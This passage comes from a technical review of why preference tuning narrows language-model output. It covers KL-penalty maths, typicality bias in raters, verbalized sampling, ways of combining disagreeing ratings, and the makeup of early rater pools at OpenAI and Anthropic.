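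Their correction replaces the usual penalty with a bonus of −ln p(y), which is larger for answers the model gives rarely. In the ideal solution, the probability of an answer is exp(r(y)) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all answers, and a 60/40 split among raters gives a 60/40 split in the output. The plain version produced gibberish, including one text repeating the word "thank" hundreds of times, because nothing kept the model's output close to readable language any more. The team then applied the bonus only to text that has a reasonable probability under the reference model, and kept the ordinary penalty for everything else.

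The correction reduced the mismatch between the tuned model and the reward model by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for the smaller OPT-1.3B. But it did not make the models more varied. Xiao and colleagues report that entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability, was lower than with standard RLHF in all 18 corrected settings they list. They think the threshold for readable text may have concentrated the models on fewer answers.

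It is also debatable whether a model should copy the raters' proportions. Xiao and colleagues imagine a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where it matters whether customers are split 90/10 or 20/80. But if a tenth of raters prefer a wrong answer to a history question, the model shouldn't give that answer a tenth of the time.

### Does the objective itself ask for one answer?

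*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the loss of variety, which developers often treat as a side effect that better training might remove, is usually the correct solution to the problem they have set. (KL, for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of the logarithm in the penalty.) Perfect data and unlimited computing power would bring the model closer to that solution. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a reward gap of 0.1 corresponds to a 52.5 to 47.5 split among raters. With that gap and β = 0.001, a value the paper describes as common, the better answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

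*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a paper on checking the steps of a model's reasoning, proves that the penalised solution gives some probability to every answer that the reference model could give, and concludes that the model cannot collapse. The proof is correct, but it holds even if an answer's probability is one in 10⁴³, and nobody will ever see an answer that unlikely. For a user, the proof is therefore compatible with the earlier result it appears to contradict.

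GX-Chen and colleagues also showed that when two answers earn exactly the same reward, as when a checker gives every correct solution to a mathematics problem a score of 1, their relative probabilities stay as they were in the reference model. If the reference model used algebra 19 times as often as geometry, the ideal tuned model will too, at any β. Tuning in this case doesn't narrow the mix of methods or make the rarer method more common.

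If both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, β mostly decides which answer becomes more likely. In one of their simulations, two good answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the reference model gave the first almost seven times as much probability. The formula gives the first about 80% of their combined probability at β = 0.5, but gives the second about 96% at β = 0.05. The two are equally likely only at β = 0.132, and in the simulation the more likely answer did change between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. A developer could hardly find the balancing value for every pair of answers to every prompt.

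Their remedy changes the reward. The developer picks a threshold for a good answer, finds the good answer z that the reference model gives most often, and gives every other good answer y this reward:

new reward = r(z) + β × (ln p₀(z) − ln p₀(y))

Rarer answers get larger bonuses, and in the ideal solution all the good answers are equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety, with no loss of quality, in language models and in models that design molecules. If the method were applied to human preferences, a 60/40 split between two answers would have no effect once both had passed the threshold. That seems reasonable for short stories, though it depends on choosing the threshold well.

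Other researchers explain the loss of diversity differently. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward, which the penalty only resists, and proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome. Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, argue that measuring departures from the reference model differently would keep reasoning models more diverse. GX-Chen and colleagues doubt that this choice matters much by itself. In their simulations, two common versions of the penalty could each produce either one answer or several, depending on β and the rewards.

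*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a cause of sameness that the ideal formula leaves out. When answers are either right or wrong, the ideal at a very small β is the reference model with its wrong answers removed, which may still be varied. But a real model may be unable to represent that ideal exactly. A small β then gives correctness so much weight that training favours a model with a few safe answers over a more varied one that sometimes errs. The paper therefore predicts, qualitatively, that a model could collapse even where the objective does not require it.

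How far this applies depends on the β that developers use and how close training gets to the ideal. Lambert says that current practice favours a small fixed β, such as 0.05, and that many recipes for training reasoning models drop the penalty. Those recipes mostly reward answers that a program can check, so raters play little part in them. Training also ends well before the ideal, and Lambert cites evidence that models which learn from their own outputs tend to settle on solutions near where they started. Kirk and colleagues found less variety with a heavier penalty, which doesn't fit the formula. The formula shows the direction in which tuning pushes a model, but the percentages in the table are better read as a limit than as a forecast.

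### A taste that nearly everyone shares

Across many prompts, preferences that differ from one prompt to the next might favour a pun in one place and a long description in another, leaving plenty of variety overall. A preference for the same kind of answer on every prompt is more worrying, even if it is weak. A 55% preference for the more familiar answer would barely show up in agreement statistics, but at β = 0.1 the model would give that answer 88% of the time.

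Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters have this typicality bias, citing several findings from psychology. People come to like things they have encountered before (the mere-exposure effect) and judge things that come easily to mind to be more likely (the availability heuristic). They also see text that is easy to process as truer and better, and they scrutinize information less when it fits what they already believe. These findings are about people in general, so the researchers still had to show that the same tendencies affect ratings of chatbot answers.

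They tested this on HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. They measured how typical each answer was by the average log-probability that a large untuned model gave its tokens (words or pieces of words). They then estimated α, the weight of typicality in the helpfulness ratings, and got 0.57 with one untuned model and 0.65 with another. An answer's chance of getting the better rating was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when it was clearly the more typical of the pair than when it was clearly the less typical.

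A broader test covered four datasets and five smaller untuned models. The models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability in 54% to 62% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. This test did not control for correctness, so some preferred answers may have been more probable because they were better. The HelpSteer test has a milder version of this weakness, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or length, and a clear answer may be both more probable and more helpful.

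To see what the bias would do, Zhang and colleagues split the reward into true quality and a bonus for typicality:

r(y) = true quality(y) + α × ln p₀(y)

They put this into the formula for the tuned optimum. Since exp((α ÷ β) × ln p₀(y)) is the same as p₀(y) raised to the power α/β, the bonus combines with the p₀(y) that was already there:

p*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality(y) ÷ β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Among equally good answers, the tuned model raises each original probability to the power 1 + α/β and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the reference model produces three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and α/β is 5. The exponent is then 6, which turns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into 0.0156, 0.0007 and 0.00006. After rescaling, the shares are about 95%, 4% and 0.4%, so the third joke almost disappears even if no rater dislikes it.

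The team estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so the two values of α are on different scales. For a 200-token answer, the total log-probability is 200 times the average, so a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.00285 on the total. At β = 0.1, the exponent drops from 6.7 to 1.03, and the three shares become 50.5%, 29.8% and 19.7%. The measured bias would sharpen the output dramatically only if answers were a few tokens long or β were much smaller. A reward model might learn a stronger bias, but the HelpSteer estimate does not establish that it does.

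### Asking for probabilities

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that requires no training, called verbalized sampling. A tuned model asked for a joke about coffee tends to give the same one each time. Verbalized sampling instead asks for five jokes with a probability for each. The model may still tend to give one particular response, but that response is now a set of jokes, which can reflect the variety the model learned before tuning. Their proof that this method could recover the original probabilities assumes that the model can report them accurately.

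With verbalized sampling, Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities that, averaged over ten trials, were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of training text. When asked for one state at a time, models kept naming states like California and Texas. Verbalized sampling also changed the plots of stories. From the opening "Without a goodbye", ordinary prompting produced three stories in which a woman named Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. Verbalized sampling produced stories about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the death of the last star, and a DJ who collapses in the middle of a song.

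Across poems, stories and jokes, the method raised diversity, measured by embeddings, to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level under ordinary prompting. Larger models gained more, and users could increase diversity further by asking only for answers with a probability below some threshold. Quality stayed about the same on the poems, although the simplest version of the method lowered it somewhat in smaller models.

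Much of the benefit may come from asking for several answers at once. In a separate study, people rated the difference between two outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Jokes scored 1.83 with ordinary prompting, 2.93 when the prompt asked for five jokes, and 3.01 when it also asked for their probabilities. Adding probabilities made more difference for poems (1.90, 2.07 and 2.39) and stories (2.74, 2.76 and 3.06).

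The researchers also used the method to write 1,000 mathematics problems for training small models. The models averaged 36.1% on three mathematics tests, compared with 34.3% when the training problems came from plain lists and 30.6% when they came from ordinary prompts.

These results are good evidence that tuned models retain answers they rarely give. They are little help in explaining why those answers became rare, because asking for five answers should help whether the cause was typicality bias, a small β or repetitive training examples.

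### Is typicality bias the main cause?

The abstract of *Verbalized Sampling* for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 still gives typicality bias a "central role" in mode collapse, but the paper's own measurements make that hard to accept. In a 70-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 3 family, the score for variety in poems fell from 45.4% before tuning to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, and then to 10.8% after DPO.

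Each stage roughly halved the remaining variety, but about 70% of the total drop came before the model had learned from any preference data, so raters' choices between answers cannot account for that part. Some of the untuned model's variety may also have been incoherence that was not worth keeping. The second halving is consistent with typicality bias, but also with the ordinary effect of a small β on any preference.

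Other studies disagree about which stage of training reduces diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After tuning, between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, got answers that all meant the same thing, though users may want that for factual questions. The same paper describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story about a lighthouse and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning could raise or lower a model's diversity towards a target, depending on the model and the data.

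Typicality bias is therefore a plausible contributor, but nobody has established how large its effect is. An experiment that Zhang and colleagues did not run could settle more of the question. It would tune the same model twice, once on ordinary comparisons and once on comparisons chosen so that the preferred answer is no more typical than the rejected one.

If the bias does matter, recruiting raters from more countries, age groups and professions might not remove it. These raters could disagree about politics, humour and good manners but all slightly prefer familiar sentences. The bias also appeared in UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, so it is not limited to one group of people, although GPT-4 may have learned it from human writing and ratings.

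A varied pool of raters might reduce the bias toward familiar text, because what feels familiar depends on what a person has read. Someone brought up on Yoruba folk tales may find different plots familiar from someone brought up on Norwegian crime novels, so their preferences would partly cancel out. Zhang and colleagues measured typicality with models trained on huge collections of text and did not compare the bias between groups of raters, so we cannot tell from their results how much of it would cancel out.

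## What happens when disputed comparisons are removed or outvoted?

In theory, a dissenting vote limits how far apart training moves two answers' scores, so deleting it should push a tuned model harder towards the majority's choice. Researchers can test this by training separate models on versions of the same human judgments that handle disagreements differently.

### Two thousand comparisons, chosen four ways

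In an early study, Gooding and Mansoor tested how rater agreement in the training data affects a reward model. They used the OpenAI summarisation data, keeping only pairs that more than one rater had judged, and made four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each. One set held the pairs with the highest agreement, another held those with the lowest, a third matched the spread of agreement in the original data, and the fourth was a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons. The sets were the same size, so the amount of data cannot explain the differences between the models.

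The set with a range of agreement levels produced the most accurate reward model, and the lowest-agreement set produced clearly the least accurate. The poor result for near-ties is expected, because when 22 raters split 11 to 11, nobody can predict a single rater's choice more than half the time, and a label that names one winner is random. The split does show that the two summaries are equally good, but accuracy at picking the winner doesn't measure whether a model has learned that.

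Gooding and Mansoor explain the weakness of the highest-agreement set differently. Its pairs are easy, so a reward model can learn to get them right from superficial features such as bad grammar, but it needs closer comparisons to learn to judge tone or concision. They suggest that developers could produce and label the easy pairs automatically and save people's time for the hard ones.

To find out what each reward model had learned, the researchers compared its scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model. A value of 1 means the model and the experts ranked the summaries in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

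| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Training on high-agreement pairs gave the best results on factual consistency, while training on pairs with a spread of agreement gave the best results on coherence and relevance. Some of this contrast may be due to chance in which pairs went into each set, rather than to a difference in what unanimous and disputed pairs teach. Gooding and Mansoor mention that the random sample had nearly the same mix of agreement as the spread set, yet those two sets differ by 0.34 on factual consistency. Averaged over the four qualities, the high-agreement and spread sets tie at 0.57, and the random sample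 is slightly ahead at 0.63.

The last step was to tune a small summarising model with each reward model. The spread set again did best and the lowest-agreement set worst, while the highest-agreement set produced no improvement on two of the three measures. All three measures count words or phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary, so they could not show whether training on unanimous pairs had made the summaries more alike.

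### Five treatments of the same ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, for which the team collected its own ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender, scoring each answer on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The team used a model without safety filters and sometimes told it to reply as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy, so the answers contained a lot that raters could object to.

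About three raters scored each of the 1,761 answers on five qualities. On average across those qualities, raters gave different scores to 85.3% of the answers. This counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as different scores, so raters took opposite sides less often than that.

The team prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used DPO to train seven models on each version. The models had 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, and other developers had already altered nearly all of them to refuse less. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1. The team also gave the models 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning.

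| Treatment of the ratings | Labels left | Change in toxicity | Average change on MMLU (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 | +0.1 |
| Average each answer's ratings | 1,761 | −0.229 | −0.3 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 | −1.0 |
| Keep one rater's score | 1,761 | −0.146 | −0.6 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | about 260 | −0.039 | −1.1 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 1.5 times as much as majority voting did, and six times as much as keeping only unanimous answers did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, and that majority voting and requiring consensus weaken training by suppressing minority views.

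The result for unanimous answers is poor evidence for this. The paper does not give the sizes of the training sets, but if raters differed on 85.3% of the answers, only about 260 were left, with about a twentieth of the labels in the full set. Almost any training works less well with a twentieth of the data. A fair test would also have trained models on 260 answers picked at random, with their disputes left in. Gooding and Mansoor's sets were all the same size, and using only high-agreement pairs made their results only modestly worse.

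The number of labels alone does not explain the result for majority voting, since averaging left the same number and did much better. The loss of minority views might explain it, but so might random tie-breaking. With about three raters and five possible scores, often no score will appear twice, and the team broke such ties at random. If three people score an answer's toxicity 1, 2 and 4, the average is 2.33, which rounds to 2, while the majority vote returns any of the three scores with equal probability. Two raters who differ always tie. In this experiment, then, a majority vote often meant picking one rater's score at random, and it did about as well as deliberately keeping one rater's score.

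A dissenter can also move an average without affecting a majority vote. Scores of 1, 1 and 5 average 2.33, which rounds to 2, but the majority label is 1. Averaging may therefore have done well because its labels were less noisy or because outvoted raters still influenced them. Repeating the experiment with ten raters per answer could separate the two explanations, since ties would be rarer but some raters would still be outvoted.

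An average combines the ratings into a single number, so a model trained on averages gets no information about whether raters disagreed. It still did nearly as well as a model trained on every rating. For reducing toxicity, including everyone's judgment in the label seems to have mattered much more than showing the model the disagreement itself.

In another comparison from the same study, the team kept all the raters but converted their five-point scores to three points, and then to yes or no with neutral scores left out. Toxicity fell by 0.225 and 0.198, respectively. Even the yes-or-no version reduced toxicity more than the five-point majority vote, so simplifying each rater's score weakened the effect less than discarding most raters' opinions.

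These results don't measure output diversity, because the researchers set the models to give their most probable answer every time, which yields only one answer per prompt. The results also don't fit well with the idea that dissent limits how much tuning changes a model. The untuned models were prone to toxic answers, so the treatment that kept all the dissent changed their behaviour most. However, that treatment had three times as many labels as averaging or voting, and the extra training may have outweighed any restraint from the dissenting ratings.

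The MMLU scores are weak evidence that filtering can reduce ability, and most of that evidence comes from one model. Qwen3-14B scored 56.9% before tuning, 59.4% after training on every rating and 51.4% after training on unanimous answers. The smallest model gained 1.3 points after training on the unanimous answers, and two of the seven models were no better than guessing before tuning. Ali and colleagues included the test only to show the models' general level. Each question also has only one correct option, so a model could keep its score and still lose alternative ways of reaching the answer.

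### Training on one group at a time

The same study tested whether it matters whose ratings a model learns from. The estimated odds of a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower for men than for women. The estimated odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals and 44% higher for Black participants than for White participants.

The researchers then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. Training on women's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.035 more than training on men's. On a scale from 0 to 1, emotional awareness was 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. Ratings of one quality did not noticeably affect the other.

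These effects are real but small. Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote changed toxicity by 0.084, more than twice as much as using women's ratings instead of men's. The comparison by ethnicity also rests on limited data, because only 138 participants were Black and each rated five answers. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers for emotional awareness. If its standard is closer to that of White liberals, models trained on other people's ratings would score lower even if those people liked their answers more.

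Raters in the narrower pools, who shared a sex, political leaning or ethnicity, still disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, and 0.35 among White participants and 0.44 among Black participants. These models therefore learned from groups with somewhat different average ratings, rather than from groups in consensus.

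The training algorithm mattered more than the choice of group. The team compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt and favours those with above-average rewards. When trained on the toxicity and emotional-awareness ratings together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020. DPO lowered toxicity more, by 0.243, when trained on the toxicity ratings alone. The two qualities partly conflict in the ratings, since people also rated as toxic 20.8% of the answers they rated as emotionally aware.

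### What a reward model does with a split vote

Toxicity is an unusual case because most developers want less of it. On ordinary chatbot requests, raters disagree over matters where both sides may be right. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues examined individual raters' votes in two datasets, MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2, which had 12,000 pairs before filtering. Raters favoured different answers in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

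The team read samples of these disputes and sorted them into ten causes, several of which could apply to one pair. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, when asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words under numbered headings and another wrote 53 words. Formatting contributed to 20% of disputes in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2, and aesthetic taste to 14% and 22%. One dispute over taste involved a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky".

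About a fifth of disputes in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2 involved an unclear request. For example, when asked to act as a PostgreSQL database server, one model described itself as robust and scalable, while the other displayed only a command prompt. Outright errors contributed to 14% of disputes in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, so removing disputed pairs would discard some errors along with a larger number of differences in taste.

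If a reward model gave long and short answers similar scores when people disagreed about length, tuning would leave both in use. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models do not score disputed pairs this way. They trained one model to predict helpfulness on HelpSteer2's five-point scale, using labels that combined several raters' scores. The average gap between its scores for two answers was 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most of them called the pair a tie. When raters strongly preferred opposite answers, the gap was 1.34, closer to the figure for agreement than to the one for a tie.

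They also calculated how often a reward model gives a disputed pair a smaller gap than an undisputed one, if we draw one of each at random. Guessing would get this right half the time. Six standard reward models, two of them large ones from other developers, got it right between 40% and 49% of the time, depending on the dataset. (Jiang and colleagues found a related weakness: reward models' scores matched people's ratings less well where raters disagreed.)

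More surprisingly, training on every rater's vote hardly helped. On MultiPref, the rate was 46% with majority labels and 44% with every vote. An ideal reward model would recover the split among raters, but a real one has to estimate it from the text of the two answers. With four votes on a pair it may never see again, it probably learns broad tendencies. If raters favour longer answers slightly more often than not, it will score the longer answer higher whether or not raters were divided on that pair.

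Training on every vote made the reward model less confident overall. For MultiPref pairs on which raters agreed, the model trained on majority labels gave the response it scored higher an average 79% chance of winning, compared with 67% for the model trained on every vote. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these probabilities correspond to score gaps of about 1.3 and 0.7. The effect of tuning depends on the score gap divided by the penalty strength, β, so replacing individual votes with majority labels has about the same effect as halving β.

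How much variety this would remove depends on β. Take two answers that the reference model gives equally often. At β = 0.5, the less favoured answer would keep about 20% of the output with the smaller gap and 7% with the larger one. At β = 0.1, it would fall below 0.1% in both cases. Majority voting therefore pushes the model harder towards one answer, but at the penalty strengths many developers use, the other answer would nearly disappear even if every vote had counted. These figures are calculated from the ideal formula. Zhang and colleagues measured the scores of reward models but did not tune a chatbot with those models.

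Majority labels also did not make the reward models worse at predicting individual raters' choices. Accuracy was 66.3% with majority labels and 64.8% with every vote on MultiPref, and 68.3% and 67.8% on HelpSteer2. Ali and colleagues had found a large penalty for majority voting. The tasks differ in many ways, but we would expect this contrast if much of that penalty came from random tie-breaking among five possible scores.

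Reward models that also predict how widely opinions vary were better at spotting disputes. AI models that act as judges, like ordinary reward models, were poor at spotting them. Zhang and colleagues gave an AI judge a popular set of instructions and found that it picked a winner in 74% of disputed MultiPref pairs and 73% of pairs on which people agreed.

When people disagreed about whether a chatbot should have refused a request, the judge preferred compliance in 68% of cases and refusal in 18%. When a request was ambiguous, it gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to answers that asked the user for clarification. Some users would rather be asked. Tuning a model to score well with such a judge may therefore produce one that seldom asks, even though no group of human raters had agreed to narrow its strategy in that way.

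### When raters would accept more than one answer

A comparison can also hide that a rater likes both answers. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, studied this in Malaysia, where even the date of independence has two reasonable answers. Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A reward model that learns from a single winning answer would treat the other date as inferior.

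Chua and colleagues wrote prompts based on Malaysian online discussions of subjects such as language, religion and work. Three AI models answered each prompt. Participants marked each answer as acceptable or not, rather than choosing a winner, and could accept all three or none. The final data cover 107 prompts, each judged by three people from a pool of 20. On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by two or more judges. The team uses the term "hidden consensus" for the answers that a single-winner rule would discard.

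The figure is less striking than it sounds, because generous judges would produce it without any consensus about particular answers. Participants approved 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. Suppose that every approval was an independent event with that probability. The chance that at least two of three people approve an answer is:

3 × 0.65² × 0.35 + 0.65³ = 0.72

The chance that at least two of the three answers to a prompt pass this test is:

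3 × 0.72² × 0.28 + 0.72³ = 0.81

With unrounded figures, the result is 80.5%, or 86 of the 107 prompts, compared with the 85 found in the study. Under the same assumption, a participant would accept all three answers about 88 times in 321 and exactly two answers about 142 times. The actual counts were 85 and 140. These totals, at least, show little sign that particular answers attracted special support.

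Still, if a typical answer satisfies about two people in three, then most of these prompts have several answers that are good enough for most people, and a forced choice marks some of those answers as rejected. It can even create the appearance of agreement. If three people are happy with both answers but all slightly prefer the first, a preference dataset will record a unanimous choice. However, the approvals cannot show that the rejected answers express distinct cultural viewpoints, which is the more interesting part of the paper's argument.

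Participants' written reasons give that part some support. For a prompt about a village proverb, all three judges accepted an answer with practical advice, and two also accepted one that explained the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than a personal insult. A rule that kept only one winner would have dropped the second answer, although the two complement each other. But the paper gives only a few such examples, which the team chose as illustrations.

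Some of the apparent distortion also comes from ties. The answer in position A won 57 prompts and the one in position B won 36, even though B had more approvals overall (220 to 212). No answer was the sole leader on 44 of the 107 prompts, so A's advantage may largely reflect how the team broke ties.

Chua and colleagues argue that recruiting more varied raters would not solve the problem by itself, because a rule that keeps one winner per prompt will discard acceptable answers whoever the raters are. This follows from the rule and does not depend on the 79% figure. Training data can preserve raters' differences on a single prompt only if the format allows two answers to be recorded as good.

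### Judgments that deserve to go

Some disagreement is noise, and a model gains nothing from learning it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should find out whether a judgment reflects a preference before considering how to combine it with others. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions about political issues on which they had no settled opinion, and often answered differently months later.

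In PRISM, a dataset of ratings by people in many countries, one person rated the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In that exchange, a user types "Hello" and the chatbot replies with a greeting and an offer of help. In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a request is, one person gave 100 to a request for help with defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

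Most scores vary less than this. When the researchers considered two PluriHarms requests equivalent, a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. But inconsistency on this scale can still change the result of a close vote. To find out how often, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful. They report that removing the less consistent raters changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

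The true effect of filtering may be smaller than the paper reports. Its appendix lists 17 prompts whose verdict changed when only the more consistent half of raters voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did. If the 18.6% adds these together, filtering out the less consistent half changed the verdict on only about 11% of prompts. The paper also says filtering shifted the average harm rating by 13 points, but 13.2 is the difference between the two halves' averages. Dropping one of two equal halves would move the overall average by about half that.

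The filter would reduce noise, but it would also make the standard stricter, because the more consistent raters gave higher harm ratings. The measure of consistency is also open to question. It compares how much a person's scores vary among prompts on one theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they vary across all of that person's prompts. Requests on the same theme can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so a careful rater who notices the difference will look less consistent than one who gives them all the same score. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering this way would improve a reward model.

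Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that the right way to treat disagreement depends on the task. When raters count how often a name appears in a document, anyone who gives a different answer has made a mistake. When they decide whether a remark is sexist, they have to draw on their own experience and beliefs, so developers should expect and record a range of answers. Many tasks fall in between. Kraus and Kroll imagine raters separating factual from evaluative statements about religion. Nearly everyone would call "Easter is a Christian holiday" factual, but people would probably split over a sympathetic comment about suffering men that ends "Bless them!"

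Like Aroyo and Welty, Kraus and Kroll warn against increasing agreement by making the rules stricter. In one project at the University of California, Los Angeles, researchers sorted television programmes by type of violence and worked hard to make their coders agree. They succeeded, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done. But Kraus and Kroll also think some judgments on subjective questions are less valid than others, since people get tired and misread instructions on those tasks too. They recommend a small pilot study in which researchers check whether clearer instructions would have settled each disagreement.

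In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues object to treating dissent as noise in training, but they want to remove disputed prompts from general tests of chatbots' abilities, where an AI judge would otherwise penalise one reasonable policy. Of the 50 prompts they predicted would be most divisive in a test called WildBench, 21 produced both compliant answers and refusals, and the judge preferred compliance every time. Removing such prompts from a test does not change how a model is trained, so it avoids the risk of removing them from training data.

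The usual filters for training data measure only how much a rater differs from the others. The rule behind the HelpSteer datasets keeps the three closest scores, so it treats a misclick and a firmly held minority opinion the same way. To tell them apart, a developer has to ask the same person again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, ideally in a later session. In their example, a project with 10,000 judgments at 50 cents each would need 500 more, adding $250 to a budget of $5,000. The developer could then drop raters who repeatedly contradict themselves and keep those who disagree with everyone else but give the same answer twice.

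## Does it matter who the raters are?

Developers choose their raters before they filter any judgments. If those raters have similar tastes, a dataset can contain too little disagreement even when it keeps every vote. The best-documented rater pools date from 2022, when OpenAI and Anthropic chose their raters in very different ways.

### Two pools from 2022

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and chose them partly for how closely their judgments matched its researchers'. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the screening tests. Candidates flagged text that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as violent or political content, and ranked several answers to the same request. The researchers compared both sets of judgments with their own, using a flexible cutoff of about 75% agreement.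 Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive requests.

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), an audit of what developers have published about their training, reports that three-quarters of the contractors were under 35, about 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree, and there were roughly as many women as men. It places 53% in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, although the first figure may describe ethnicity rather than residence. Either way, the pool was more mixed by origin than by age or education. The screening may also have removed some of the variety that came with origin, because the contractors who passed had ranked answers much as OpenAI's researchers did.

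*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic hired Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and later added freelancers from Upwork. Instead of screening these workers for agreement with its researchers, Anthropic spot-checked their writing, guessing that people who had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers well. The workers agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time. Those who often raised difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores, because sophisticated answers are harder to choose between, so a filter on agreement would have favoured people who asked easy questions.

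When the team first looked for its most prolific workers, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of this dataset. A demographic survey drew answers from 28 "select" workers, who regularly got high-priority tasks, and 115 general workers, who mostly got occasional "red-team" tasks, in which they tried to provoke harmful replies. A minority of workers also did most of the red-teaming in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), where about 50 of some 300 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks.

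Of the general workers who answered, 82% were White and 1% Hispanic. The select workers were 68% White, and 89% of them were under 45. The pool was narrow in nationality and ethnicity, yet the workers' choices often differed from the researchers'. Bai and colleagues mention in an appendix that RLHF still greatly lowered the entropy of the models' output, making it less varied. As with OpenAI's summaries, this happened even though the feedback was far from unanimous. However, the team had discarded comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference.

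Other early projects also had skewed rater pools. Google's *LaMDA* (2022) used 116 people for safety ratings, and its raters were disproportionately aged 25 to 34. Stiennon and colleagues described their raters as varied but more likely to be White and American. Screening raters for agreement was common enough that *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, lists agreement with other raters and with experts as the two standard criteria.

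### What laboratories disclose now

Chalkidis's audit covers six families of models up to GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. The developers published less about their raters as the models improved.

| Models | Early disclosure about raters | Latest disclosure in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | Number, demographics and screening | Nothing (GPT-5) |
| Anthropic's Claude | Demographics and hiring methods | Outside platforms manage the workers, who compare and test outputs (Claude 4) |
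| Google's Gemini | Considered diversity for "certain" data projects | Nothing (Gemini 2.5) |
| Meta's Llama | Screening tests, perhaps only for people who wrote example answers | Some data comes from people hired through vendors (Llama 4) |
| Google's Gemma | Nothing | Nothing (Gemma 3) |
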